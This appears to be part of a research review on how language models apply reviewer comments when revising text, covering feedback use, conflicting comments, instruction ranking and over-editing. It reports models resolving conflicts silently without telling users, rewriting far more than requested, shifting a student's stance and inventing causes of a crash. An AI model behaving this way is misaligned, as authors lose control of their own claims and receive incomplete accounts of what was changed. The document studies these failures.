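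A high score from an AI reviewer does not replace that check. Liao and colleagues used another model to delete only the unsupported qualifications from the rewritten paragraphs. AI reviewers then scored the paragraphs 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale, although the PhD students had found most of the qualifications they examined redundant. Part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the deletions, but AI reviewers still appear to give higher scores to text that sounds cautious, whether or not it answers the concern.

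A system that can collect new evidence has better ways to meet a comment. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI system the code for 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of them rejected and five borderline, and let it run experiments. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in the execution of the research, but only two of 18 concerning the central idea, partly because Vats and colleagues did not allow it to replace a paper's main contribution. They told it to record a concern as unresolved if addressing it would require such a change. Recording unresolved concerns would also suit an author who uses a model only to edit text. The reviewer's question about other clinics could stay on a list of open points until someone finds the figures.

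### How much do better comments help?

If vague comments were the only problem, accurate and specific feedback should solve it. Two studies test this, but both use answers to questions instead of documents, so they can show whether a model corrects a fault it is told about, but not whether it also preserves an author's claims.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up nearly ideal conditions for using feedback. One model, the solver, answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model compares it with the correct answer, and with a full solution where one exists, then explains the error without revealing the answer. The solver, which can see all its earlier attempts and the feedback, then tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

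The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini gave the most detailed feedback. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, factual knowledge, science questions and two kinds of multiplication. Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. It stayed below what a model would reach by using all the feedback. Even the best models remained 15–25% short of this target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few answers can change its figure a lot.

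Poor feedback explains only a minority of the remaining errors. On four of the tasks, another model classified the questions Claude 3.7 still got wrong at the end. It attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Its classifications matched those of human annotators in 96% of the cases checked.

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models resisted correction more when they were confident in their first answer, when a question was about well-known people or things, or when it needed more reasoning steps. None of these was consistently related to the failures. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the problem. Making a model generate 25 answers and discard those it had already tried improved accuracy, but not enough to reach the target.

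Some of the failures called "resistance" may reflect a lack of ability, since a model can understand that its multiplication is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. In one task the models had to apply the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic to ordinary numbers, and none exceeded 20% accuracy. A reviewer's comment is often easier to act on, because the reviewer can give the correct figure or suggest a sentence. The experiment is most relevant to comments that point out a flaw in an argument without suggesting how to fix it.

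Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much user feedback helps a model fix its answers beyond what it can fix by itself. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about or corrected an answer, and had models revise each answer with and without the user's feedback. Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without.

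Feedback also helped the stronger model resolve a larger share of its failures. Gemini 3 Flash failed without feedback in about 300 cases and resolved 215 of these with it. Qwen3-8B failed in about 740 and resolved 274. These figures are approximate because a language model judged whether each issue was resolved. On a sample of the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

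Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, on a second set of cases where Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted the errors themselves. They took good answers to difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, and introduced one error into each, such as reversing a condition or removing an essential detail. They varied how much the feedback revealed. The table shows how often each model repaired the error.

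| Feedback the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Reviewers often stop at the third level, as many did in *Re3*. An author can turn such a comment into an instruction before passing it to the model. In this experiment, that extra detail improved the smaller model's result by about 15 percentage points but the larger one's by only three. The benefit might be greater in a real revision, where the model may need to be told what the author is willing to change as well as what is wrong.

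## What does a model do when comments contradict each other?

Making a comment more specific doesn't help if it contradicts another comment. In the clinic report, C2 and C3 would conflict even if each reviewer had dictated an exact first sentence. The model has to drop one comment or write something else, and the author needs to know which it did.

### Open and hidden conflicts

C2 and C3 conflict openly, as anyone who reads them together can see. "Cut this paragraph" and "expand this paragraph" would do the same.

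A hidden conflict appears only when someone works out what the comments require together. Suppose a reviewer asks for three examples of patients' questions, at about ten words each. After C1, C4 and C5 the report has 81 words, so the examples would bring it to about 111, 21 over the limit. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, counts instructions as conflicting only if no possible output satisfies them all. By that test these instructions don't conflict, because the model could delete a few of the author's sentences to make room. They do conflict if the author also wants every sentence kept in full.

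In that case, any two of the three requirements (the examples, the full set of sentences and the 90-word limit) can be met together, but not all three. *VCIFBench* (2026), a test of instructions about videos, includes three-way conflicts like this. A model that compares comments two at a time would miss them. Detecting other hidden conflicts requires knowledge of the subject. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026) plants contradictions in requests for scientific computing, such as a boundary condition that doesn't fit the stated geometry.

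A comment can also contradict the author's claim. Suppose a reviewer writes, "Delete the condition about nurses, because clinics can ignore the replies." No other comment contradicts this, but the draft does. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test for AI reviewers, handles disputes between reviewers separately from disputes between a reviewer and the author. It recognises a dispute with the author when the author states that the reviewer is wrong. An author who has just pasted in a batch of comments usually hasn't written a reply like that, so the model has to find the disagreement by reading the draft.

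*PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies a similar problem in personal assistants. A request for a seafood restaurant looks harmless until the assistant connects it with a stored note about a friend's shellfish allergy. Each case had about four relevant facts on average, and these were hard to find with standard search methods because they often had little obvious connection with the request. The nurse condition in the clinic report is easy to find, but in a long paper, the claim that a comment undermines may be many pages from the passage the reviewer was discussing.

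### Ways to respond

The table shows five ways a model could deal with C2 and C3.

| Response | First sentence of the revision | What the author learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask | Unchanged until the author replies | C2 and C3 conflict |
| Choose and report | "The service may reduce non-attendance." | The model followed C3 and left out C2 |
| Offer both | One confident version and one cautious version | C2 and C3 conflict |
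| Choose silently | "The service clearly reduces non-attendance." | Nothing |
| Blend silently | "The service clearly may reduce non-attendance." | Nothing |

Blending two conflicting comments can work. The compromise sentence about the four clinics might satisfy both reviewers, but "clearly may" would satisfy neither. Some pairs of requests cannot be blended. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) told models to answer entirely in English and also entirely in French. An answer in one language with a translation attached breaks both rules, and they scored it as following neither.

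### Models can find conflicts but seldom mention them

*ConInstruct* measures whether a model can find conflicting requirements in a task, and what it does when it is just asked to do the task. He et al. started with 100 requests for emails, plans, stories, answers, reviews and articles. GPT-4o added six types of requirement to each request (content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style), then wrote further requirements to contradict them.

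The test has nine types of conflict. In six, two requirements of the same type conflict, such as a formal and an informal tone. In the other three, a phrase requirement conflicts with a keyword, content or style requirement. For example, one instruction bans the word "unforgettable" but requires the opening "Embark on an unforgettable journey". Most of the conflicts are obvious, but a few take some arithmetic to notice, such as five paragraphs of at least 80 words each in an email of at most 300.

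He et al. first asked models directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. They used 864 instructions with one conflict each and the 100 original instructions with none. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 score, at 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.3%. Random guessing would score about 49%. Conflicts between requirements of different types were usually harder to find. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% on conflicts within a type and 75% on those between types.

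An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a model made, but we can work this out from the scores for the nine types. They imply that Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 852 of the 864 conflicts and DeepSeek-R1 found 794. Claude still scored lower because it also reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 compatible instructions, compared with eight for DeepSeek-R1.

When the models received only the task, they behaved very differently. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the conflict in 45%, the highest share of the six models tested. It asked the user what to do in 36% of cases, and in 9% it made its own choice and said so. (GPT-4o classified the responses, and people agreed with its classifications on 98% of a sample.) The Claude models mentioned conflicts more often when the instruction contained more of them.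 For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six. A model is therefore more likely to say nothing about contradictions when a batch of comments contains one than when it contains many.

Later experiments by Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found the same gap. They gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal authority, such as giving affirming feedback and giving challenging feedback. When asked whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. When the models did a task in those roles, 22% of their responses described the roles as incompatible, 36% hinted at some tension and 42% mentioned nothing.

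Lee and colleagues conclude that models often recognise a conflict and settle it without telling the user. Their results show that models can detect the conflict when asked directly, but not that they detect it while revising. A direct question prompts a model to check for contradictions, which it may never do when its task is to write. If models do detect conflicts while revising but don't report them, asking them to report should be enough. Otherwise, they need a separate step to compare the comments.

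Models may mention conflicts even less often in practical tasks. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, for tasks such as choosing a tool or naming a file. For every model, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some warnings.

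In all these experiments, the model has to write a new text or take an action. When revising, it can also leave the author's sentence alone. It could respond to C2 and C3 by keeping "probably", which would do little harm if the model told the author. The models in the flagging tests are also older or smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

### Which comment wins?

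*ConInstruct* found that models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting requirements. It tested this on three of its nine conflict types by placing the new requirement either before or after the original one. If models also favour the last reviewer comment, an author could put the most important one there.

Laddha and colleagues found the reverse when two conflicting instructions shared a message. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first, depending on the model. That share was only 23% to 63% when each instruction came in its own message. Their instructions were single lines from different sources, such as a user and a saved note, while He and colleagues used requests of well over 100 words and tested mostly different models. Lee and colleagues found that order had only a small effect. So the advice to put the important comment last could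 backfire, particularly if the author pastes the whole batch into one message.

A model's biases can also decide which comment it follows. Geng and colleagues gave six models pairs of contradictory requirements without saying which mattered more, and averaged the results over both orders of each pair. All six models favoured writing at least ten sentences over writing fewer than five. They differed on word counts, with Qwen2.5 7B strongly favouring answers under 50 words and Llama 3.1 8B favouring answers over 300. If one reviewer says "cut" and another says "expand", the result might depend on which model the author uses.

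A response that combines two conflicting instructions can still favour one of them. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, 45% of responses followed one role and dropped the other, 30% combined them, and 23% answered for each role separately. But 35% of the combined answers still leaned towards one role. When the roles were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the combined answers favoured the buyer. When one role called for figures and the other for plain language, 45% leaned towards plain language, and a simple count confirmed that answers written for both roles contained far fewer numbers than those written for the quantitative role alone. In a report like the clinic's, such a compromise could remove the evidence that one reviewer had asked for. A language model judged how far most answers leaned, so the exact shares are uncertain.

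The form of the request changed the response much more than small differences in wording. Models more often answered for each role separately when the prompt named the two roles one after the other, and more often took one side when the prompt merged the roles' traits into a single description. By analogy, an author who keeps each reviewer's comments under a separate label may be more likely to see both options than one who merges them into a single list. If a program merges the comments, it should at least leave the contradictions in. *TreeReview* (2025), a system for AI peer review, instructs its model to preserve all conflicting viewpoints rather than resolve them when it combines reviews.

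### Why ranking the sources does not settle the dispute

AI companies train models to rank instructions by source. Instructions from the company that deploys the model usually outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text from a web page or a tool. C2 and C3 have the same source, so this ranking doesn't determine which one the model should follow.

Models don't follow the ranking reliably even where it applies. Geng and colleagues put one requirement in the system message, which carries the deploying company's instructions, and a contradictory one in the user's message. The six models they tested met a requirement 75% to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When two requirements conflicted, the models followed the higher-ranked one only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

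An author could instead rank the reviewers, such as by telling the model to follow the statistician over everyone else. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a general version of this idea. The researchers tagged instructions within a single message with up to 12 ranks and told models to follow the higher-ranked instruction in any conflict. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the 853 tasks. This score overstates the problem, because a task counted as failed if the model missed any requirement, including those that nothing contradicted. But ranks and conflicts did cause part of the difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell by 24 percentage points when the researchers added more of them without changing the number of requirements to satisfy.

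Reasoning before answering helps models apply a ranking. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, the largest Qwen3.5 model followed the stated ranks in 76% of its decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it. A clear ranking of two or three reviewers may therefore work fairly well with a strong model.

Still, the many-tier test assumes that someone has already ranked the instructions. If two instructions share a rank, the test requires the model to follow the one that appears later in the prompt. For two reviewers of equal standing, the result would then depend on the order in which the author pasted their comments. Ranking reviewers is also crude, since C3's reviewer may know most about evidence and C4's reviewer most about approved terms. An author could rank each comment separately, but ranking C3 above C2 already settles the conflict between them.

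The model's own priorities can't be relied on to resolve the contradiction, because they may not form a consistent order. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a graph, with an arrow from each instruction to the ones it overrides. The arrows can change with the context and can form a loop. For example, a model might put brevity above detail, detail above caution, and caution above brevity, which no ranked list can describe. Laddha and colleagues' results suggest that the outcome is hard to predict. For conflicts among three or five instructions, even predictions based on the observed results for the same sources in the same order identified the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies.

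Tang and colleagues propose that models check disputed premises against a trustworthy outside source. This would help if two reviewers gave different patient numbers, because the model could check the clinics' records. It would not help with a disagreement about taste. In one of their examples, one reader of a short story likes a fast plot and a clear ending while another likes introspection and ambiguity, and no further fact would show which reader a judge should follow.

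Newer models are good at deciding which requests to accept when each comes with a name and a level of authority. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models requests from several people in an organisation and asked which to accept. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored an F1 of about 97%. The accepted requests were harder to carry out when others conflicted with them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%. But these conflicts had a correct answer, which depended on the organisation's goals and on who outranked whom. Yang and colleagues warn that without an explicit rule, a model may favour whoever writes most assertively. It could then follow C2 over C3 just because C2's reviewer was blunter.

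When people of equal standing disagree, they usually refer the matter to someone with the authority to decide. *CoCoReviewBench* settles disputes between reviewers by consulting the meta-review, a summary that weighs the individual reviews. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that work for different people, describes two organisations' agents drafting a shared contract. Neither side may overwrite the other's text, and disputed clauses go to human lawyers. When reviewer comments conflict, the text's author normally has that authority.

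### Should the model always ask?

He and colleagues think the best response to a conflict is to ask for clarification, because that leaves the decision to the user. They tried to get models to do this by prompting them to check for conflicts first and ask about any they found. The table shows how often four models asked about a real conflict with and without this prompt, and how often the prompt made them question an instruction that had no conflict.

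| Model | Asked about a real conflict, no prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with prompt | Queried a conflict-free instruction, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The prompt works, but the share of needless questions it produces depends on how common conflicts are. If one batch in five contained a conflict, GPT-4o would correctly query about 19 batches in every 100 and needlessly query another 32. With most questions needless, an author might stop reading them carefully. If half the batches contained a conflict, there would be 48 useful questions and 20 needless ones. These estimates assume that the rates from short writing tasks carry over to revisions. In *ConInstruct*, the user also received no text until they answered the model's question,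 so a needless question about one comment would hold up all the others.

There is a good argument for asking anyway. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often omit what seems obvious to them from a request, as the clinic author did with the nurse condition. A model could be able to write either version and still have no way to know which one the author would accept.

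Asking the author a question makes sense when p × L is greater than the burden of the interruption, where p is the probability that the model's choice would be wrong and L is the harm to the author if a wrong choice goes unnoticed. L is tiny when the choice is between two spellings of a word, but large when a comment removes the nurse condition, so in that case even a small chance of error justifies a question.

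Making a choice and reporting it is often an easier way to avoid the same loss, since the author receives a complete text and can reverse the choice. It works less well when much else depends on the choice. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied AI research agents whose users had left out important information. The agents mostly didn't notice, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing. This may be because the agents noticed only the most damaging gaps, but it still shows that stating an assumption doesn't make the answer good. A wrong assumption at the start of a research task can undermine all the work that follows. A model could reasonably settle C2 and C3 itself and report the choice, since a mistake there affects only one sentence,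 but it should ask first if reviewers disagree about whether the report should recommend adoption at all.

The author could also ask for the revised text together with a list of every comment the model did not fully apply, and the reason. Yang and colleagues similarly required each model to list the requests it accepted and those it refused. Unlike the prompt in *ConInstruct*, asking for this list would not delay work on the compatible comments. But the list could only include conflicts the model had noticed, and none of these experiments tests such a list on a revision.

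## How much do models change that nobody asked them to change?

A list of unapplied comments shows an author which requests the model dropped, but not which changes it made that no reviewer requested. In the faulty clinic revision, five of the ten edits addressed none of the comments, and one of those five weakened the nurse condition.

Researchers can measure over-editing in prose by comparing a model's revision with one that a person made from the same draft. In code, they can compare a model's fix with the smallest possible one.

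### Student essays and expert feedback

The experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues is the nearest to the clinic author's situation. They used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, arguing for or against self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft, covering word choice as well as claims, evidence and reasoning, and the students had then revised their own work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. (Their figures label the Claude model 3.5 Haiku, but their sample essays label it Haiku 4.5.)

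The students and the models received the same feedback, so the feedback alone can't explain why one revision changed more than the other. Each model also received one of five instructions.

| Instruction | What the prompt asked the model to do |
| --- | --- |
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
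| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas in the draft |

The researchers compared vocabulary using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the word frequencies of two texts differ. It is zero when both texts use the same words equally often. The students' revisions mostly diverged from their drafts by 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku changed the essays least of the three models, but its general revisions averaged 0.476. GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly three times the students', and many of its essays exceeded 0.7.

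The models also made the essays less personal. Under the "minimal" instruction, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay. In a separate study of 100 people writing about money and happiness, those who relied heavily on a model were about 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those who wrote without one.

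### Did the models change what the students meant?

In some essays, the models changed the writer's position. One student argued that self-driving cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence when revising. Under the "minimal" instruction, GPT-5 mini changed the conclusion to say that the cars "present serious trade-offs" and "offer real benefits for certain groups". The new version still recommended improving ordinary cars, but a reader would think the student was much less opposed to self-driving ones.

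Abdulhai and colleagues say that such changes were frequent, but they didn't count how many of the 86 essays ended with a different conclusion. They measured only how far each essay's wording and content moved. An essay's intent can change even when that distance is small, since adding one "not" can reverse a claim and leave nearly all of the text as it was.

A larger change may also be a better revision. The expert had asked for improvements, and nobody graded the revisions, so the students may have changed too little. Students revising an essay for a study have less reason to work hard than an author whose report is about to go to a health service.

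Another reason the students' revisions are an imperfect standard is that authors can change their minds. In one draft, a student weighed both sides of self-driving cars and ended up wary of them and unwilling to buy one. In the revision, the student added a firm thesis that "we should not popularize self-driven cars into our society". GPT-5 mini also added a thesis in its general revision, but wrote "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". Neither statement was in the draft, and the model's fits the draft's mixed tone about as well as the student's does. The model could not have determined from the draft which thesis the student would choose, so it could only have asked or left the thesis open.

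The same revision also invents causes for a car crash, a fault that is easier to judge. The draft opens with friends of the student's roommate, whose car swerved into a tree on a slippery road, and gives no cause beyond the road. GPT-5 mini added "impaired driving judgment, and a momentary lapse of attention", which accuses real people of something the student never said. No feedback on style or argument could have justified the addition.

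The results for the "minimal" instruction are weaker evidence than they appear. Abdulhai and colleagues describe it as a request for only the necessary corrections, but the prompt in their appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". If they used that prompt, it is unsurprising that the models rewrote the essays. Average vocabulary divergence under this instruction was 0.57 to 0.62, higher than Claude Haiku's figure for general revision. On one embedding scale, the three models moved the essays by 0.23 to 0.31, about as far as when asked to expand the text (0.20 to 0.38).

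The "grammar" instruction is a fairer test of whether models make changes nobody requested, and it produced much smaller shifts, of 0.04 and 0.05 for two of the models on the same scale. But the prompt still included the expert's feedback, which often asked for changes to the content. On a second embedding scale, grammar revisions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini shifted the text about three times as far with the feedback as without it. Much of the shift therefore probably came from the models following the feedback.

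The essay that called self-driving cars a hindrance supports this explanation. The draft warned that hackers could cause accidents but didn't say how. GPT-5 mini's grammar revision added that they could exploit a car's systems and disable its safety features. The student's revision added a similar explanation, so the expert had probably requested one. The model had received a request to correct grammar along with requests to improve the argument, and it resolved the conflict without reporting it. It also limited the conclusion to "the near term", which the student's revision didn't do.

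Because the models were small, the exact distances are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The study shows that these models replaced far more of the students' wording than the students did, and that some of the replacements changed claims. It can't show how often an author would have objected.

### A check on rewritten peer reviews

A much larger check of newer models found that they could change nearly all of a text's wording while rarely changing its stance. In *PEERREVEAL*, Li, Duarte and Li (2026) needed reviews in which a person had formed the opinions and a model had only written them up, so that they could build a program to detect AI-written peer reviews. They produced 1,810 such rewrites with five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

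One model turned each review into notes that listed the review's judgement, reasons and questions in order. The writing model then wrote a new review from the notes, without access to the original. Its instructions were to preserve the reviewer's main judgement, reasons and stance and to add no substantive claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each rewrite with the original.

The rewrites were judged faithful in 91.2% of cases. They kept the original stance in 99.4% of pairs, all but about 11 reviews, and kept 95.4% of the main reasons on average. The unfaithful rewrites mostly dropped a detail, such as a citation or a correction to a particular line.

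These rates are likely higher than an author would see. Every rewrite had passed a check for fidelity to its source before it entered the collection, so the worst ones were missing. The models also only had to express a fixed set of opinions in new words. They didn't have to apply comments that pulled the text in a new direction, as the students' feedback did. Li, Duarte and Li don't report comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones.

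A peer review also states its stance more openly than most texts, often as a recommendation to accept or reject. The nurse condition in the clinic report is easier to overlook. A revision that dropped it would still support adoption, so a judge might record the stance as unchanged and the dropped condition as a missing detail.

Faithfulness was 97.9% for machine learning reviews, 88.8% for reviews from the journal *PeerJ* and 86.7% for reviews from *Nature Communications*. For the two journals, the prompt also prohibited direct paraphrase and told the model to reconstruct the review independently, which may have led it to drop details. The reviews also differed, so the prompt may not be the reason for the lower scores.

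The two studies are compatible. In the essays, large changes in wording came with some changes in meaning, but the reviews show that wording can change a lot without the meaning changing. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Li, Duarte and Li told the models what to preserve, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues didn't tell them to keep the student's position. Neither study ran the same task with and without such an instruction, so we have to look at code to see its effect.

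### Code with a known smallest repair

Zhu and colleagues started with 400 working Python functions, about ten lines long on average, and planted one or two small faults in each. A fault might be a "less than" sign in place of "less than or equal to". About half of the repairs required changing a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none affected more than two lines.

The researchers then measured how much each model changed beyond the known repair:

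excess = d(model's repair, faulty program) − d(known repair, faulty program)

Here d is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one program into the other, divided by the length of the longer program. An excess of zero means the model's repair was as small as the known one. Zhu and colleagues calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the function's tests, so a model could not score well by leaving the function unchanged.

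The average excess over 50 model settings was 0.195. In a function of average length, about 110 tokens, that is roughly 21 extra changes to fix a fault that needed fewer than two. Models differed widely, and some that repaired many functions also rewrote a lot. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 82% of tasks, but its excess was about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

The average combines many small repairs with some very large ones. On an expanded version of the test, five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs. About a third were no larger than the known repair, but 6% had an excess of at least 0.5, which means the model changed more than half of the function.

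GPT-5.5 sorted these 530 largest repairs into categories, and a repair could belong to several. The repairing model had added unnecessary checks or fallbacks in 64% of repairs, solved the whole task again instead of fixing the fault in 63%, changed the program's outputs or side effects in 35%, and added extras such as plots or reports in 24%. Four other models applied the same categories to a sample of repairs and mostly agreed with GPT-5.5, although less so on changes to outputs.

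When a model edits code, changing the program's output is the closest parallel to changing a claim in a text. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to correct a condition, a timing error and a line number in a program that recorded processor use. It fixed all three but also replaced the program's line-by-line records with a single block in another format. Although the repair passed every test, another program that read the old records could now fail. An author who checks only whether the revision reflects the reviewers' comments could similarly miss a weakened condition on a claim.

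Zhu, Chai and colleagues also planted faults in working programs, sometimes several at once, in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026). They measured edit precision, the share of a model's edits that were necessary. Models such as GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed more than 76% of the tests, but their precision was below 45%, so more than half of their edits were unnecessary. The faulty clinic revision would score 50%, since five of its ten edits served a comment.

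### Telling the model to keep the rest

Telling models to preserve the original code reduces over-editing without making the repairs worse. Zhu, Lim and Kan added only "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to their standard prompt, which ended with "Fix and complete my function". The average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 model settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, with gains in 40 of the settings.

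The table shows five of the models with high reasoning effort.

| Model | Excess, standard prompt | Excess, with the clause | Passed, standard prompt | Passed, with the clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.097 | 0.048 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
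| GPT-5 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 71.3% | 78.5% |

The clause helped most with the models that over-edited most, but they still over-edited more than the others. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 changed about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.7 did without it. An author who needs a light edit may gain more by choosing a different model than by improving the prompt.

More specific instructions worked better in a smaller test with one model, Qwen3-14B. Its excess was 0.123 with the standard prompt and 0.074 with the clause. Asking for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and a limit of three edited lines lowered it to 0.024. With the three-line limit, the model repaired slightly fewer functions than with the other preservation instructions. A limit on the number of changes could do more harm in prose, where one comment may require edits in several places. If the clinic author allowed only three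 edits, the model could not apply both C4 and C1.

The Precise Debugging Benchmark reports less encouraging results. Precision stayed below 45% even when the prompt explicitly asked for minimal debugging, and letting models work in several rounds or as agents did not substantially improve it. The two results are consistent if the instruction prevents some needless edits but leaves many others. Even with the clause, the excess in the experiment by Zhu, Lim and Kan amounts to about 14 unnecessary changes in a function of average length.

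For prose, a comparable instruction would be "Apply only these comments and leave every other sentence exactly as it is, unless a comment makes a change to it necessary." The exception is for comments that require changes elsewhere in the text. The evidence from code suggests that this instruction would help, and the author only has to add one sentence. But without the tests that reveal when a model has preserved too much code, an author has to read the revised text to find out.

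### Over-correction in grammar tools

Grammar correction falls between code and essays. Most sentences have only a few acceptable corrections, but a fluent rewrite can also be grammatical. Researchers call it over-correction when a model changes words that contained no error, for example by rewriting a whole sentence that was only missing an article.

Some apparent over-correction results from flaws in the test data. *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?* (2023) examined GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model now more than three years old. When the researchers built their own set of 1,000 Chinese sentences, they found that many supposed over-corrections responded to real faults of grammar or expression in the test data. In other cases, the model changed a sentence's expression and structure but kept its grammar and spelling accurate. An author may accept such a change in an email but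 object to it in a legal notice, so whether it counts as damage depends on what the author asked for.

*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) proposes a way to reduce over-correction without further training. One model corrects the same text several times, and a program keeps only the edits that appear in most of the outputs.

Voting could work because it tends to remove edits that a model makes only occasionally, but it also reinforces needless edits that the model makes often. Suppose a model makes a needed correction in 90% of its outputs and one particular needless change in 30%. If the program keeps any edit that appears in at least two of three independent outputs, it keeps the correction 97% of the time and the needless change 22% of the time. But if the model makes the needless change in 80% of its outputs, the program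 keeps it 90% of the time.

Voting among a model's outputs has a serious limit for essays. Abdulhai and colleagues found that all three models moved very different essays in the same direction, so a vote would probably keep that shift. Voting also needs edits small enough to match between outputs. If a model rewrites a paragraph in three different ways, few edits will appear twice, and the vote may discard a change that a reviewer asked for. The method therefore suits a spelling or terminology comment better than a request for a clearer argument.

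### Why do models over-edit?

Researchers have proposed several causes and tested some of them, mostly in code.

Zhu, Lim and Kan suggest that models misread the task, responding as if the user wanted the most robust program rather than a small repair. Their preservation clause tested this idea, and the result supports it. With it, the models made smaller repairs without losing accuracy, so a lack of ability can't explain the edits that disappeared, though it may explain some of those that remained.

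Zhu, Lim and Kan compared versions of the same models with and without extended reasoning. Under the standard prompt, reasoning slightly reduced unrequested edits for most models, but Claude Opus 4.7 edited slightly more with it. GPT-5.5 changed about the same amount of code with reasoning but made it noticeably more complex. When the prompt included the preservation clause, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2 worse. An author therefore can't rely on a higher reasoning setting to keep a draft intact.

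Larger versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder generally repaired more functions but did not steadily make smaller edits. The excess change was 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version. This weakens the objection that Abdulhai and colleagues used small models, since larger ones might have written better essays and still replaced as much of the students' wording. But the result comes from one older family of coding models, so it doesn't settle the question for prose.

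Some planted faults led to much larger rewrites than others. Errors in selecting part of a list produced the highest excess, 0.353. Models repaired 87% of the functions containing these errors, so difficulty was not the reason. Zhu, Lim and Kan think a model may take such an error as a sign that the surrounding code is also unsafe, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a vague comment such as "the evidence here is weak" could lead a model to rewrite more of a report than a comment naming the faulty figure would.

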